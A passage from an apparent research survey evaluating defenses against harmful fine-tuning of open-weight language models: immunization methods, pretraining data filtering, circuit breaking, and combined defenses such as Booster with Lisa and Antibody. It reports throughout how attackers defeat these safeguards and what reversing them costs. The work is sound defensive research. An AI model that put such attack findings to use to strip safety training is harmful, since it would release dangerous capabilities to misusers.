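Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, studied the gap between the simulated attacker and the real one more systematically. They argue that researchers usually test immunized models against attackers close to the simulated one, which can hide how narrow the protection is. In each experiment, they changed only one part of the attack, either the harmful data, the training settings, or the parameters the attacker starts from.

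Most of their tests are on image models. The "harm" is either copying an artist's style without permission or learning to recognize categories that the developer wants to withhold. They measure how much protection is left by

protection = 100 × (U_0 − U_1) / U_0,

where U_0 is how well an ordinary model does the harmful task after the attack, and U_1 is how well the immunized model does it. If the ordinary model reaches 50% accuracy and the immunized one 40%, the protection is 20%. A negative value means that the immunized model learned the harmful task better than the ordinary one.

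The table shows averages over five artists' styles for two immunization methods, IMMA and CLAMP. The data column combines several changes to the harmful data, and the last two columns show results for the largest change tested.

| Method | Attack as simulated | Harmful data changed | Learning rate changed | Starting parameters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA | 20.0% | 6.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| CLAMP | 29.5% | 15.5% | 9.2% | 9.6% |

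Each change removed about half the protection or more. The protection was modest even against the expected attacker, who got 70% to 80% as close to the artist's style as with an ordinary model. MIMA, which immunizes a model against several styles at once, did worse. Its average protection dropped from 20.8% to −5.3% when the learning rate changed.

The results for image recognition were more mixed. When the harmful data changed, a method called CondNum lost all its protection on two of four tasks but kept most of it on another, where protection fell from 35.6% to 26.6%.

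Preparing for a particular change didn't help much either. Li and colleagues immunized models with IMMA using five different captions for the training images instead of the original method's one. Against an attacker who used yet another kind of caption, average protection was 8.8%, compared with 9.1% for the original version. Matching the attacker's learning rate during immunization also didn't restore the protection.

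The evidence on language models comes from an appendix and covers only CLAMP, tested on three small models of 1.5 to 2 billion parameters. Li and colleagues measured the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning, as judged by two moderation models. When the attack matched the simulated one, the immunized models gave harmful answers to 0.56% to 4.81% of requests. With different harmful data, they did so for 59.84% to 82.34%.

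The changed data also made the attack far more effective against ordinary models, so the apparent collapse is partly due to a stronger attack. In one of the comparisons, the harmful share was 59.8% for the immunized model and 57.8% for the ordinary one, so CLAMP gave no protection. With the original data, the immunized model's share was 1.2%, which Li and colleagues put at about 80% lower than the ordinary model's. That implies a share of only about 6% for the ordinary model. Since the original attack barely damaged even an unprotected model, CLAMP's low scores against it were not strong evidence of protection.

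In the same comparison, a less targeted, largely random change to the harmful data lowered the protection from about 80% to 44%. The immunized model was therefore more fragile to some changes than to others, and an honest user might still benefit from the immunization.

Li and colleagues didn't test RepNoise, Booster or TAR, and on language models they varied only the data. But *One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys 15 defenses against harmful fine-tuning of language models and also concludes that defenses tested only against fixed attackers fail against attackers who adapt to them.

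### Is it enough to raise the attacker's cost?

An advocate of immunization can accept all these results and still argue that a defense doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. Rosati and colleagues count a defense as successful if breaking it takes more training than the attacker's budget allows. Dahlgren and Muhamed likewise give a model credit for staying safe longer, even if it eventually fails. Many people who might misuse a model have little skill or patience, and some of them will give up if their first few attempts fail or produce an unusable model.

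Li and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which no feasible attack should produce a useful harmful model. One successful attack shows that a defense fails this standard. Under the cost standard, the same attack only shows that breaking the defense takes no more resources than that attack used.

The cost standard seems the more sensible of the two, because developers accept imperfect protection elsewhere. A filter that removes 92% of harmful examples, for instance, is still useful. But the reply succeeds only if the extra cost is large enough to matter, and there are reasons to doubt that it is.

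Fine-tuning a small model takes very little computing time. In the Booster experiments, a job with 1,000 examples took 0.10 hours, so a defense that made the attacker train ten times as long would add less than an hour. Larger models take longer to train, so the same tenfold increase would be a bigger obstacle.

Only one person has to do the work of breaking an open-weight model's defenses, because that person can publish the unsafe version for everyone else to download. This undermines the argument that such defenses stop unskilled attackers, who can use a model that someone more skilled has already broken and shared.

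An attacker can also switch to a different model. Making harmful fine-tuning harder is therefore most valuable when the protected model is more capable than any unprotected one, and that advantage may not last long. Even a delay of a few months could help if it gave others time to prepare, but none of these studies measured such a delay.

Measuring the cost properly would mean looking for the cheapest attack that succeeds, where success means a model that answers harmful requests and keeps its general abilities. Roughly,

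cost = computing cost of all runs, including failed ones + cost of the data + cost of skilled labor,

and the number that matters is the lowest total over all the attacks tried. Researchers would need the same figure for an ordinary version of the model, since the defense deserves credit only for the difference.

None of the experiments described here does this. Tamirisa and colleagues average TAR's results over many attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works, so the worst result matters more than the average. Dahlgren and Muhamed come closer by testing the model throughout the attack, but only every 100 steps, so they can't distinguish a defense that fails at step 10 from one that fails at step 90. They also stop after 500 steps, and a model that is still safe then might fail at step 600 or step 60,000.

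A better test would train both the immunized and the ordinary model until they reached the same level of harmfulness, then compare the steps, examples and computing time each needed. This would still not measure the skill required, which may be the largest obstacle for an attacker. To measure that, a developer could give independent teams with different levels of experience the same budget and a full description of the defense, and record how many succeed and how long they take. The developer should also count failed runs, since they use up an attacker's time and computing resources.

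The benefit of making harmful fine-tuning harder also depends on what a successful attacker would gain. In a 2025 study listed by Huang and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning only slightly increased the biological and cybersecurity risks of a leading open-weight model. If that is still true, even a strong defense would prevent little serious biological or cybersecurity harm. The result might differ for a more capable model, so a developer would need to repeat the test before each release.

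## Filtering the pretraining data instead

If a developer takes dangerous material out of the pretraining data, the model never learns it. Attackers may still be able to remove the model's refusals, but they will get poor answers to questions about that material. Unlike a filter on customers' uploads, this defense also works for open-weight models.

### Absent knowledge and trained refusal

Refusal is a single behavior that a model applies to many questions, so training on a few examples can undo it. Facts are learned more separately. Suppose a developer teaches a model the melting points of 1,000 compounds and then trains it to refuse questions about them. An attacker who trains it to answer ten of those questions will probably recover the other 990 melting points, because they are still in the weights. If the model had never seen any of them, the same training would teach it only those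 ten and make it guess when asked for the rest.

Real knowledge isn't quite so separate, since a model can infer some facts from others. But the contrast fits the earlier evidence that safety training mostly leaves harmful abilities in place, and that training a model on some harmful examples makes it more likely to answer other harmful requests.

Filtering the pretraining data does not protect a model's refusals. After harmful fine-tuning, a model trained on filtered data may comply with harmful requests as readily as any other, and a judge that marks willing but wrong answers as harmful would give it a high harmfulness score. Researchers therefore test the model's knowledge.

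### How Deep Ignorance filtered its data

The main study is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), mostly by researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion, in a stage called annealing, included more scientific text and instructions. The models differed only in how the researchers filtered the data, so any difference in knowledge should come from the filter.

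The full filter has three steps:

1. Use a language model to extract technical terms from papers on biology related to biological threats. This produced a blocklist of 6,178 terms.
2. Search every training document for these terms, and keep any document that contains fewer than two. About 92% of the web documents passed.
3. Run a small classifier on the remaining documents and remove those it scores above a threshold.

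The "strong filter" skips step 3 and removes everything the blocklist flags, which was 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the annealing documents. The "weak filter" treats the web documents the same way but uses the classifier on the annealing documents, removing 5.0% of them.

The blocklist is crude and includes terms as ordinary as "bioinformatics". In one test, it caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little.

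Filtering was cheap compared with training. Even with all three steps applied to all the data, it added 0.83% to the computation.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to biological threats but not dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so they dropped 405 questions that three other language models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also used a version in which the model is not shown the choices together, and its answer is the choice to which it gives the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

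The table also includes four tests of general ability. MMLU consists of exam questions, and PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag it picks a plausible continuation.

| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
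| MMLU | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| PIQA | 76.4% | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| LAMBADA | 47.1% | 54.1% | 47.3% |
| HellaSwag | 55.8% | 55.8% | 55.9% |

Filtering barely reduced the models' general ability. On the multiple-choice biology questions, it only halved their lead over random guessing. The blog post accompanying EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes the biology scores as close to chance, which is accurate only for the second test.

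The unfiltered model had also learned little of the material the filter targets. Llama 3.1 8B, a commercial model of similar size, scores 64.6% on the same multiple-choice questions. The small share of relevant documents that a filter misses might matter more for a model that learns more from each one.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 biology papers from which the test's creators drew their questions. Each attack made two passes through the papers, in about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. This is long for a fine-tuning attack but only about 0.06% of the tokens used in pretraining. Two of the four attacks trained all the parameters and two used LoRA.

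For comparison, the researchers attacked unfiltered models defended after pretraining with circuit breaking, either alone or together with latent adversarial training. Circuit breaking trains the model to keep its usual internal activations on harmless text while pushing those on harmful text in an unrelated direction, so that it can't process the harmful text properly. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's activations in ways chosen to provoke unwanted answers, and trains the model not to give them. The researchers left out TAR because of the weaknesses described earlier.

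O'Brien and colleagues plot the scores after these attacks but don't list them. According to EleutherAI, every model's biology score rose, but the filtered models still scored noticeably lower than the unfiltered one at the end. The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little fine-tuning.

The claim that filtering is more than ten times as resistant compares numbers of training steps, not test scores. Earlier defenses typically failed within a few hundred steps, while the filtered models stayed below the unfiltered one for 10,000. If a defense fails at step 500, the ratio is at least 20. But a model counts as resistant if it hasn't caught up with the unfiltered one, even if it has learned something. The University of Oxford (2025) therefore overstated the result when it announced that the filtered model had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities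 even after further training.

Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, but it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. A user who adapts a filtered model to ordinary work is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

### Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model

Filtering and circuit breaking have different weaknesses, so the researchers also tried them together. The table summarizes the results. Circuit breaking performed about equally well overall with and without latent adversarial training.

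| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen solved questions in the prompt | Helps somewhat | Helps more | Resists well |
| Prompt text optimized by an algorithm | Better of the two on average | Helps less | About the same as filtering |
| Disturbing the model's activations | Better when answers are scored separately | Better on multiple choice, with latent adversarial training | Better than either |
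| Fine-tuning on biology papers | Stays below the unfiltered model | Fails early | Perhaps slightly better than filtering |
| Passage containing the answer in the prompt | Fails | Resists | Resists |
| Fine-tuning, then the passage | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The main limit of filtering, shown in the last two rows, is that a filtered model can still use the missing information when it appears in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Without the abstract, a filtered model did little better than guessing, but with the abstract in the prompt, it did nearly as well as an unfiltered model. Circuit breaking prevented this because it disrupts the model whenever the model processes such text, wherever the text comes from. But an attacker who has the weights can first remove the circuit breaking by fine-tuning and then supply the text.

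O'Brien and colleagues reply that somebody who can find the right passage can also read it, so the model adds little. This is convincing when the answer is one line in an abstract, but less so when the model can search the web and combine findings from many papers, which takes a person considerable expertise to do well.

They also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers with errors, then mixed the false versions into the annealing data. This slowed fine-tuning attacks slightly on the multiple-choice test, but on other tests it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

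### Harms that don't depend on rare knowledge

Most of the harmful requests in the earlier experiments don't require specialist knowledge. A model can write a threatening letter using only what it learned from ordinary text, and no practical filter could remove everything that helps it do so.

O'Brien and colleagues tested pretraining data filtering on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues, one of which was trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to this fine-tuning, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. Circuit breaking worked better on these models.

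Their tentative explanation is that filtering can suppress knowledge that comes from a small set of documents, but not a general tendency such as rudeness or willingness to comply. The two sets of models also differed in size and training. If the explanation is right, filtering the pretraining data can't replace the defenses in the earlier sections, which try to preserve refusals of all kinds.

A model may also not need to know about a danger to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained filtered models to refuse medical questions but answer others. One filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same refusal training, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests.

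That model was trained on data with individual medical tokens removed. Another model, trained on data with whole medical documents removed, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. So how a developer filters the data can affect how well refusal training works later.

### Tests at other scales

Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. In their main method, a classifier marks each medical token, a placeholder replaces it, and the model isn't trained to predict it. This keeps the harmless parts of a document that mentions medicine only briefly. Their largest model did only as well on medical text as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, it did as well as one trained with about 1/30. Both gaps grew with model size.

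They also fine-tuned the filtered models on medical text until their performance matched that of a model trained on unfiltered data. They compared these with a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's representations of unwanted text, much as RepNoise does. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained without medical tokens needed 13 times as much text to recover as the RMU model, while the model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much.

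*Deep Ignorance* also removed whole documents, so the comparable ratio is 1.5, well below its claim of more than ten. The studies differ in model size, subject and the defense they compared with filtering, and Rathi and Radford measured full recovery, which O'Brien and colleagues did not observe. Still, the size of the advantage clearly depends on the test.

Commercial developers have published much less. According to EleutherAI, some say they filter pretraining data for safety, but none describes its method, how much data it removes or what effect the filtering has.

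Anthropic has since published its own experiment. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because guessing scores 25%, so the model's lead over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Tests of harmless abilities showed no significant loss. The researchers did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge.

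### What it costs to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many, since longer training costs an attacker little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one of the full attacks would cost about $50 in rented computing. They call this the price of reversing the filter, although the attacked models still performed worse than the unfiltered one.

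Their own experiments did reach full recovery. They trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, which learn from protein sequences as language models learn from text. Some developers of biological models already leave out viral data, so the team compared models trained with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at tasks involving viral proteins, but had almost no effect on their performance with other proteins.

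Fine-tuning on the missing data then restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this cost between $47 and $79 in computing. The cost rose with model size, so recovery might become expensive for much larger models, but nobody has tested that. The model also became slightly worse on other proteins.

Advocates of filtering can reply that the attacker's main difficulty is getting the data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and they expect genuinely dangerous material to be harder to collect. The protein experiments partly support this argument, since the models had to train on a family of viruses to do well on it and did not readily generalize from other families. But Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding data out of their estimate because most protein data is public. Filtering should therefore protect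 best against attackers who lack the expertise to find or recognize the right material.

### Does missing information guarantee slow recovery?

Filtering rests on the intuition that a model can't quickly recover what it never learned. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that this doesn't follow, because how much the weights reveal about some data is separate from how fast a model can learn that data.

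One of their examples uses a model with a single parameter, which starts at 0. The harmful data is one number, either +1 or −1, and every safe example is 0. Suppose each training step moves the parameter halfway to the current example. If the harmful example comes last, the parameter ends at +0.5 or −0.5. If three safe examples follow it, the parameter ends at +0.0625 or −0.0625. The sign reveals the harmful number in both cases, but an attacker has to move the parameter further to reach that number in the second. They also construct a model that contains no information about the harmful task and still learns it in one step.

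Rosati and colleagues attacked the *Deep Ignorance* models after rewriting their weights in a way that left every output unchanged but altered how the models responded to training. On the questions used in the attack, the filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one. The researchers conclude that filtering itself may provide little or no resistance.

Their results don't fully support that conclusion. On questions held back from the attack, the filtered model still scored 54.0%, compared with 60.0% for the unfiltered one. The gap had been almost 15 points before the rewriting, so most but not all of it disappeared. The attack was also short, at 293 steps, and they ran it only three times per model. The results do show that a developer can't infer resistance from the filtering itself and has to measure it against attackers who prepare the model first.

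### Deciding before pretraining

A developer who finds a gap in a pretraining filter has to train the model again. This takes about five days on 128 powerful GPUs for a *Deep Ignorance* model and would take far longer for a large commercial model. The developer also has to decide in advance which knowledge is dangerous, and some legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers, will want what the filter removes.

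However, removing too little is the more serious mistake, because the released copies keep the dangerous knowledge. If the filter removes too much, a developer can fine-tune the model on the missing material for users it trusts, or supply the material in their prompts. This favors broad filters, at least where the loss of general ability is as small as in these experiments.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to train a model on all the data while steering the dangerous knowledge into a set of parameters that developers can delete before release. A developer could keep the complete model for trusted users and publish the reduced one. Attackers needed as many fine-tuning steps to restore the knowledge as they did with a strict filter, but the reduced model was slightly worse on general knowledge.

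## Whether combining stages adds protection

In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, filtered pretraining data and circuit breaking together resisted some attacks that defeated one of the two defenses used alone. A provider that runs a fine-tuning service can combine more defenses, but most published defenses act at only one stage, so few experiments show how much a second one adds.

### Measuring what a second defense adds

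Suppose an undefended model has a harmful score of 40% after fine-tuning. Defense A alone lowers the score to 10%, and defense B alone lowers it to 20%. Combining them can't lower the score by the sum of their reductions, because that sum is 50 points and the score starts at 40%.

It makes more sense to compare proportions. B halves the harmful score when used alone. If it works independently of A, it should also halve the 10% that A leaves, which gives 5%. In general,

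predicted joint score = (score with A × score with B) / undefended score.

The defenses reinforce each other if the joint score is below 5% and overlap if it is above 5%, perhaps because they prevent many of the same harmful answers. B can still be worth adding despite some overlap, since a joint score of 7% is better than A's 10%. But B adds no protection if the joint score is 10%, and it makes protection worse if the score is higher than that.

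The test is not very informative when scores are very low. Nguyen and colleagues measured a harmful score of 2.1% for an undefended model fine-tuned on clean math problems. If the formula predicts 0.5% and the joint score is 1%, the defenses technically overlap, but there was almost no harmful output left for them to prevent.

### Why the harmful ratio matters

A filter lowers the harmful ratio p, immunization changes how fast the harmful score rises with p, and repair acts on the fine-tuned model. If the score were simply proportional to p, a filter would cut it by the same proportion with or without immunization, and the two defenses would be independent. In practice, immunization often works well at low ratios and fails at high ones, so a filter could lower p enough for immunization to work.

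Huang and colleagues' results for Booster and competing methods allow a rough test. Suppose 20% of an upload is harmful and a filter removes about four-fifths of the harmful examples, which lowers the harmful share, p, to about 5%. We can then use the undefended model's score at p = 5% as an estimate for filtering alone, and the immunized model's score at p = 5% as an estimate for both defenses together. With neither defense, the score at p = 20% was 61.7% on film reviews and 40.0% on math.

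| Immunization and task | Filter alone | Immunization alone | Predicted for both | Measured at p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, reviews | 21.9% | 55.2% | 19.6% | 12.1% |
| RepNoise, reviews | 21.9% | 55.5% | 19.7% | 20.7% |
| Booster, reviews | 21.9% | 25.5% | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| Vaccine, math | 14.8% | 24.6% | 9.1% | 4.5% |
| RepNoise, math | 14.8% | 34.9% | 12.9% | 16.6% |
| Booster, math | 14.8% | 17.3% | 6.4% | 7.7% |

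Vaccine benefits most from the filter. On reviews, Vaccine barely helps when 20% of the data is harmful, but it nearly halves the score when 5% is. Booster and the filter reinforce each other on reviews and overlap slightly on math. RepNoise adds little to the filter on reviews and makes the result slightly worse on math.

The same calculation can be applied to repair, using the Panacea paper's earlier results. Filtering alone would lower the harmful score from 67.0% to 27.5%, and Antidote alone lowered it to 35.3%. The formula predicts 14.5% for the two combined, and Antidote's measured score at p = 5% was 14.0%, so their effects look almost exactly independent.

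These figures assume that the examples the filter misses are no more damaging than average. A real filter would tend to miss disguised examples, which might also be harder for the other defenses to handle.

### Booster combined with Lisa

The best direct evidence comes from pairing Booster with Lisa, the method that repeats safety training during fine-tuning. Lisa acts at a different stage from Booster, though it is neither a filter nor a repair. Nguyen and colleagues tested the pair on three models, with uploads of 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful. The predictions in the table come from the formula above.

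| Model and task | No defense | Booster | Lisa | Predicted for both | Measured for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, reviews | 36.3% | 14.3% | 22.9% | 9.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, news | 34.6% | 15.9% | 20.9% | 9.6% | 1.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, math | 23.9% | 9.1% | 5.9% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| Qwen-2-7B, reviews | 33.9% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen-2-7B, news | 31.0% | 3.5% | 15.3% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
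| Qwen-2-7B, math | 14.5% | 2.2% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, reviews | 40.8% | 28.5% | 34.7% | 24.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, news | 39.9% | 19.2% | 33.3% | 16.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, math | 32.1% | 22.1% | 13.0% | 9.0% | 1.2% |

On Llama and Gemma, the two defenses clearly reinforced each other. The effect was most striking for Gemma on film reviews, where neither defense did much alone but together they prevented about nine-tenths of the harmful answers. On Qwen, the defenses were roughly independent, and the scores were so low that the differences amount to a few answers out of 699.

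This test is more convincing than most for two reasons. Booster with Lisa was a rival to Nguyen and colleagues' own method, so they had no reason to favor it. They also built separate sets of harmful examples for safety training, the simulated attack and the final test, because these sets had overlapped in earlier work, including the Booster experiments.

In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues had tested the same pair on math problems. On Llama2-7B, the joint score stayed between 1.6% and 2.1% as p rose from 5% to 20%, while the predicted score rose from 2.5% to 6.4%. The joint score also fell further below the predicted score as the upload grew. With 500 examples, the joint score was 1.4% and the predicted score 1.5%. With 2,000, they were 2.0% and 6.4%.

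One possible explanation is that Booster slows the model's drift toward harmful answers and Lisa's repeated safety training reverses that drift before it accumulates. Used alone, Lisa has to reverse a larger drift each time, and Booster lets a small drift continue for thousands of steps. This would explain why the combination is most useful in long or heavily poisoned fine-tuning jobs, but neither paper tested it.

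On Gemma and Qwen, though, the defenses overlapped in the Booster paper. The formula predicts scores of about 0.5% and 0.6%, but Booster and Lisa together scored 1.1% and 1.7%. Only 10% of the data in that test was harmful, and Booster alone had already brought Gemma down to 2.3%, so Lisa could not lower the score much further.

### Antibody's two-stage design

Antibody, Nguyen and colleagues' own method, also combines immunization with a change to fine-tuning, but the researchers designed the two parts to work together. Its immunization step tries to place the model where the harmful loss h(w) is flat. They define the sharpness of that loss as

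sharpness(w) = h(w) − lowest value of h within distance ρ of w.

In practice, they estimate the lowest value by taking one step of length ρ in the direction that lowers h fastest. This makes sharpness the same quantity as the drop that Booster penalizes. The difference is in how heavily each method penalizes it. Booster uses a fixed weight λ, while Antibody recalculates the weight at every training step:

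λ = max(0, ξ − (s · g) / ‖s‖²),

where g is the gradient of the loss on safety examples, s is the gradient of the sharpness and ξ is a setting, 5 in the experiments. Suppose s = (2, 0) and g = (4, 1). Lowering the safety loss then also lowers the sharpness, and λ = 5 − 8/4 = 3. If g is (−4, 1) instead, safety training makes the model sharper, and λ rises to 7 to compensate.

Antibody also simulates a harmful training step and trains the model to give a generic refusal after it, which keeps the refusals working for the next stage. CTRAP, by contrast, uses a similar simulated step to make the model collapse.

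During fine-tuning, Antibody gives each uploaded example a weight that depends on how the model currently responds to it. For a prompt x_i with the customer's answer y_i, and a generic refusal y_r, the score and weight are

r_i = log(π(y_i | x_i) / π(y_r | x_i)), weight_i = exp(r_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(r_j / τ),

where the sum runs over the examples in the batch and τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the weights differ. A model that still prefers to refuse a harmful request gives it a low score. If a batch holds two benign examples with scores of 2 and 1 and a harmful one with a score of −3, the weights are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. Ordinary training would give each example a third. The harmful example therefore has almost no influence, and the provider never has to choose a cutoff or delete anything.

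The main table gives harmful score and task accuracy for Llama-2-7B with 20% harmful data. For AlpacaEval's general instructions, accuracy is the share of answers GPT-4 preferred to a reference answer.

| Defense | Reviews | News | Math | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 / 92.7 | 34.6 / 85.4 | 23.9 / 10.9 | 39.5 / 61.4 |
| Vaccine | 44.2 / 91.7 | 39.7 / 82.4 | 23.6 / 11.7 | 55.9 / 54.3 |
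| Lisa | 22.9 / 92.5 | 20.9 / 84.5 | 5.9 / 9.2 | 11.4 / 57.6 |
| Booster | 14.3 / 92.6 | 15.9 / 86.7 | 9.1 / 16.3 | 36.9 / 65.2 |
| Antibody | 1.5 / 93.6 | 1.2 / 87.3 | 1.2 / 15.1 | 24.2 / 58.1 |

Antibody almost eliminates the damage on three of the tasks. On math, its harmful score stayed between 0.95% and 1.29% as p rose from 0 to 25%. The score also stayed below 10% when Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned for 100 passes instead of 20. A learning rate of 10⁻⁴, however, weakened Antibody considerably.

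AlpacaEval is the exception. The harmful score there is more than twice Lisa's, and the win rate is lower than an undefended model's. The weighting may be part of the reason, because the formula compares the probability of a whole answer with that of a short refusal, and longer answers generally have lower probabilities. A long, harmless answer could therefore get nearly as low a weight as a harmful one. Nguyen and colleagues assume answers of similar length in deriving the method, which is reasonable for film-review labels but less so for general instructions.

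### What each part of Antibody contributes

Nguyen and colleagues measured the contribution of each part on the math task by adding them one at a time.

| Parts in use | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training and fine-tuning | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| Flatness | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| Flatness and weighting | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| Flatness, weighting and the refusal step | 1.2% | 15.1% |

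They did not test the weighting alone, so we can't use the formula to tell whether the two stages reinforce each other. By the formula, the stages would be independent if weighting alone had a harmful score of 8.2%, since 13.0 × 8.2 / 23.9 is about 4.4. Any higher score would mean reinforcement. That seems likely, because the weights are only useful while the model still prefers to refuse harmful requests, and a model with ordinary safety training loses that preference faster.

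The refusal step provides a partial test. When Nguyen and colleagues added it to Booster without the weighting, the harmful score fell from 9.1% to 5.3%. The same proportional improvement would have taken Antibody from 4.4% to 2.6%, but its score fell to 1.2%. The refusal step therefore seems to help more when the weighting follows it, as Nguyen and colleagues intended. Without the weighting, it made Booster worse on larger uploads, raising the score from 44.5% to 48.5% with 2,500 examples.

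In the ablation, flatness alone scored 13.0%, worse than Booster's 9.1% on the same task. This is hard to explain because the two differ mainly in the changing weight λ, and Nguyen and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that replacing Booster's fixed λ with theirs consistently improved Booster.

Antibody also does only slightly better than Booster combined with Lisa. It had the lower harmful score in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, usually by about a point, but on Gemma with film reviews it scored 11.3%, compared with 4.1% for Booster and Lisa. Its advantage is clearer in task accuracy on Llama, where it reached 87.3% on news and 15.1% on math, while Booster and Lisa reached 83.5% and 12.2%. Most of the protection seems to come from defending at both stages rather than from the particular methods.

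### Using the same kind of data at three stages

The only experiment here that covers the periods before, during and after fine-tuning comes from Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Data to Defense*, apparently a retitled version of *Buckle Up*. They use one defense three times. It rewrites ordinary training examples so that they also teach the model to respond safely:

1. Take ordinary questions and answers, equal to 5% of the fine-tuning data.
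2. Ask GPT-4o to rewrite them using phrases from a list of more than 500 related to safety and responsibility.
3. Discard any rewrite whose helpfulness rating has fallen by more than 10%.
4. Keep the three remaining rewrites with the highest perplexity and repeat the process, for five rounds by default.

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If the model gives every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Liu and colleagues reason that the model has more to learn from text it predicts poorly.

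The provider can train on the rewritten examples before the customer's job (immunization), mix them into the upload (a fine-tuning-stage defense) or use them for a short round of training afterwards (repair). Each score in the table is the share of harmful test requests that did not get a safe answer after an attack in which 10% of the data was explicitly harmful. The predicted score for three defenses combined is the product of their separate scores divided by the square of the undefended score.

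| Model | No defense | Before only | During only | After only | Predicted for all three | Measured for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 84.8% | 55.4% | 16.4% | 8.3% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 80.8% | 56.4% | 20.4% | 6.9% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 88.3% | 64.7% | 27.8% | 12.5% | 2.9% | 3.5% |

Using the defense at all three stages gives close to the protection expected if each stage worked independently. A second attack, which trained the model to obey every instruction, gave a similar pattern, with joint scores of 0%, 1.4% and 2.0%, where independence would predict 0.8%, 0.8% and 1.6%. The last round comes after the attack, so it also restores what the attack removed. Without that, the result would be more surprising, because every round uses the same kind of data and later rounds might only repeat what the model had already learned. If the model defended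 at all three stages trained on more rewritten examples in total, some of its advantage may come from the amount of data rather than the timing.

Training after fine-tuning was the best single option on every model. Liu and colleagues say this is because the last round of training has the most influence. Adding the two earlier stages still removed 72% to 90% of the unsafe answers that remained after the explicitly harmful attack.

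The combination didn't reduce helpfulness either. GPT-4o rated Llama's answers to ordinary questions 3.91 out of 5 on average with all three stages and 3.74 with no defense. But Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4o's helpfulness ratings to choose the training examples, so this measure favors their method. Their sample rewrite opens with an announcement of a "helpful, responsible, and respectful response", which would annoy a customer who wanted only a label for a film review.

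They also tested a crude filter that drops the 20% of examples with the highest perplexity. It lowered Llama's share of unsafe answers from 84.8% to 65.3%, but they didn't combine it with the other stages.

### Combining two defenses at one stage

Vaccine and Booster both act during safety training, and combining them has been less successful. Huang and colleagues combined Vaccine's worst-case disturbance and Booster's simulated harmful step in a single objective, using 500 safety examples. Averaged over five upload sizes, the harmful score was 62.1% with Vaccine, 45.1% with Booster and 41.2% with both, a small gain over Booster alone. Accuracy on the film-review task was 0.7 points lower than with Booster alone. They give no undefended score for this setting, so the independence test can't be applied. With 2,500 uploaded examples, the harmful score with both methods was still 68.7%.

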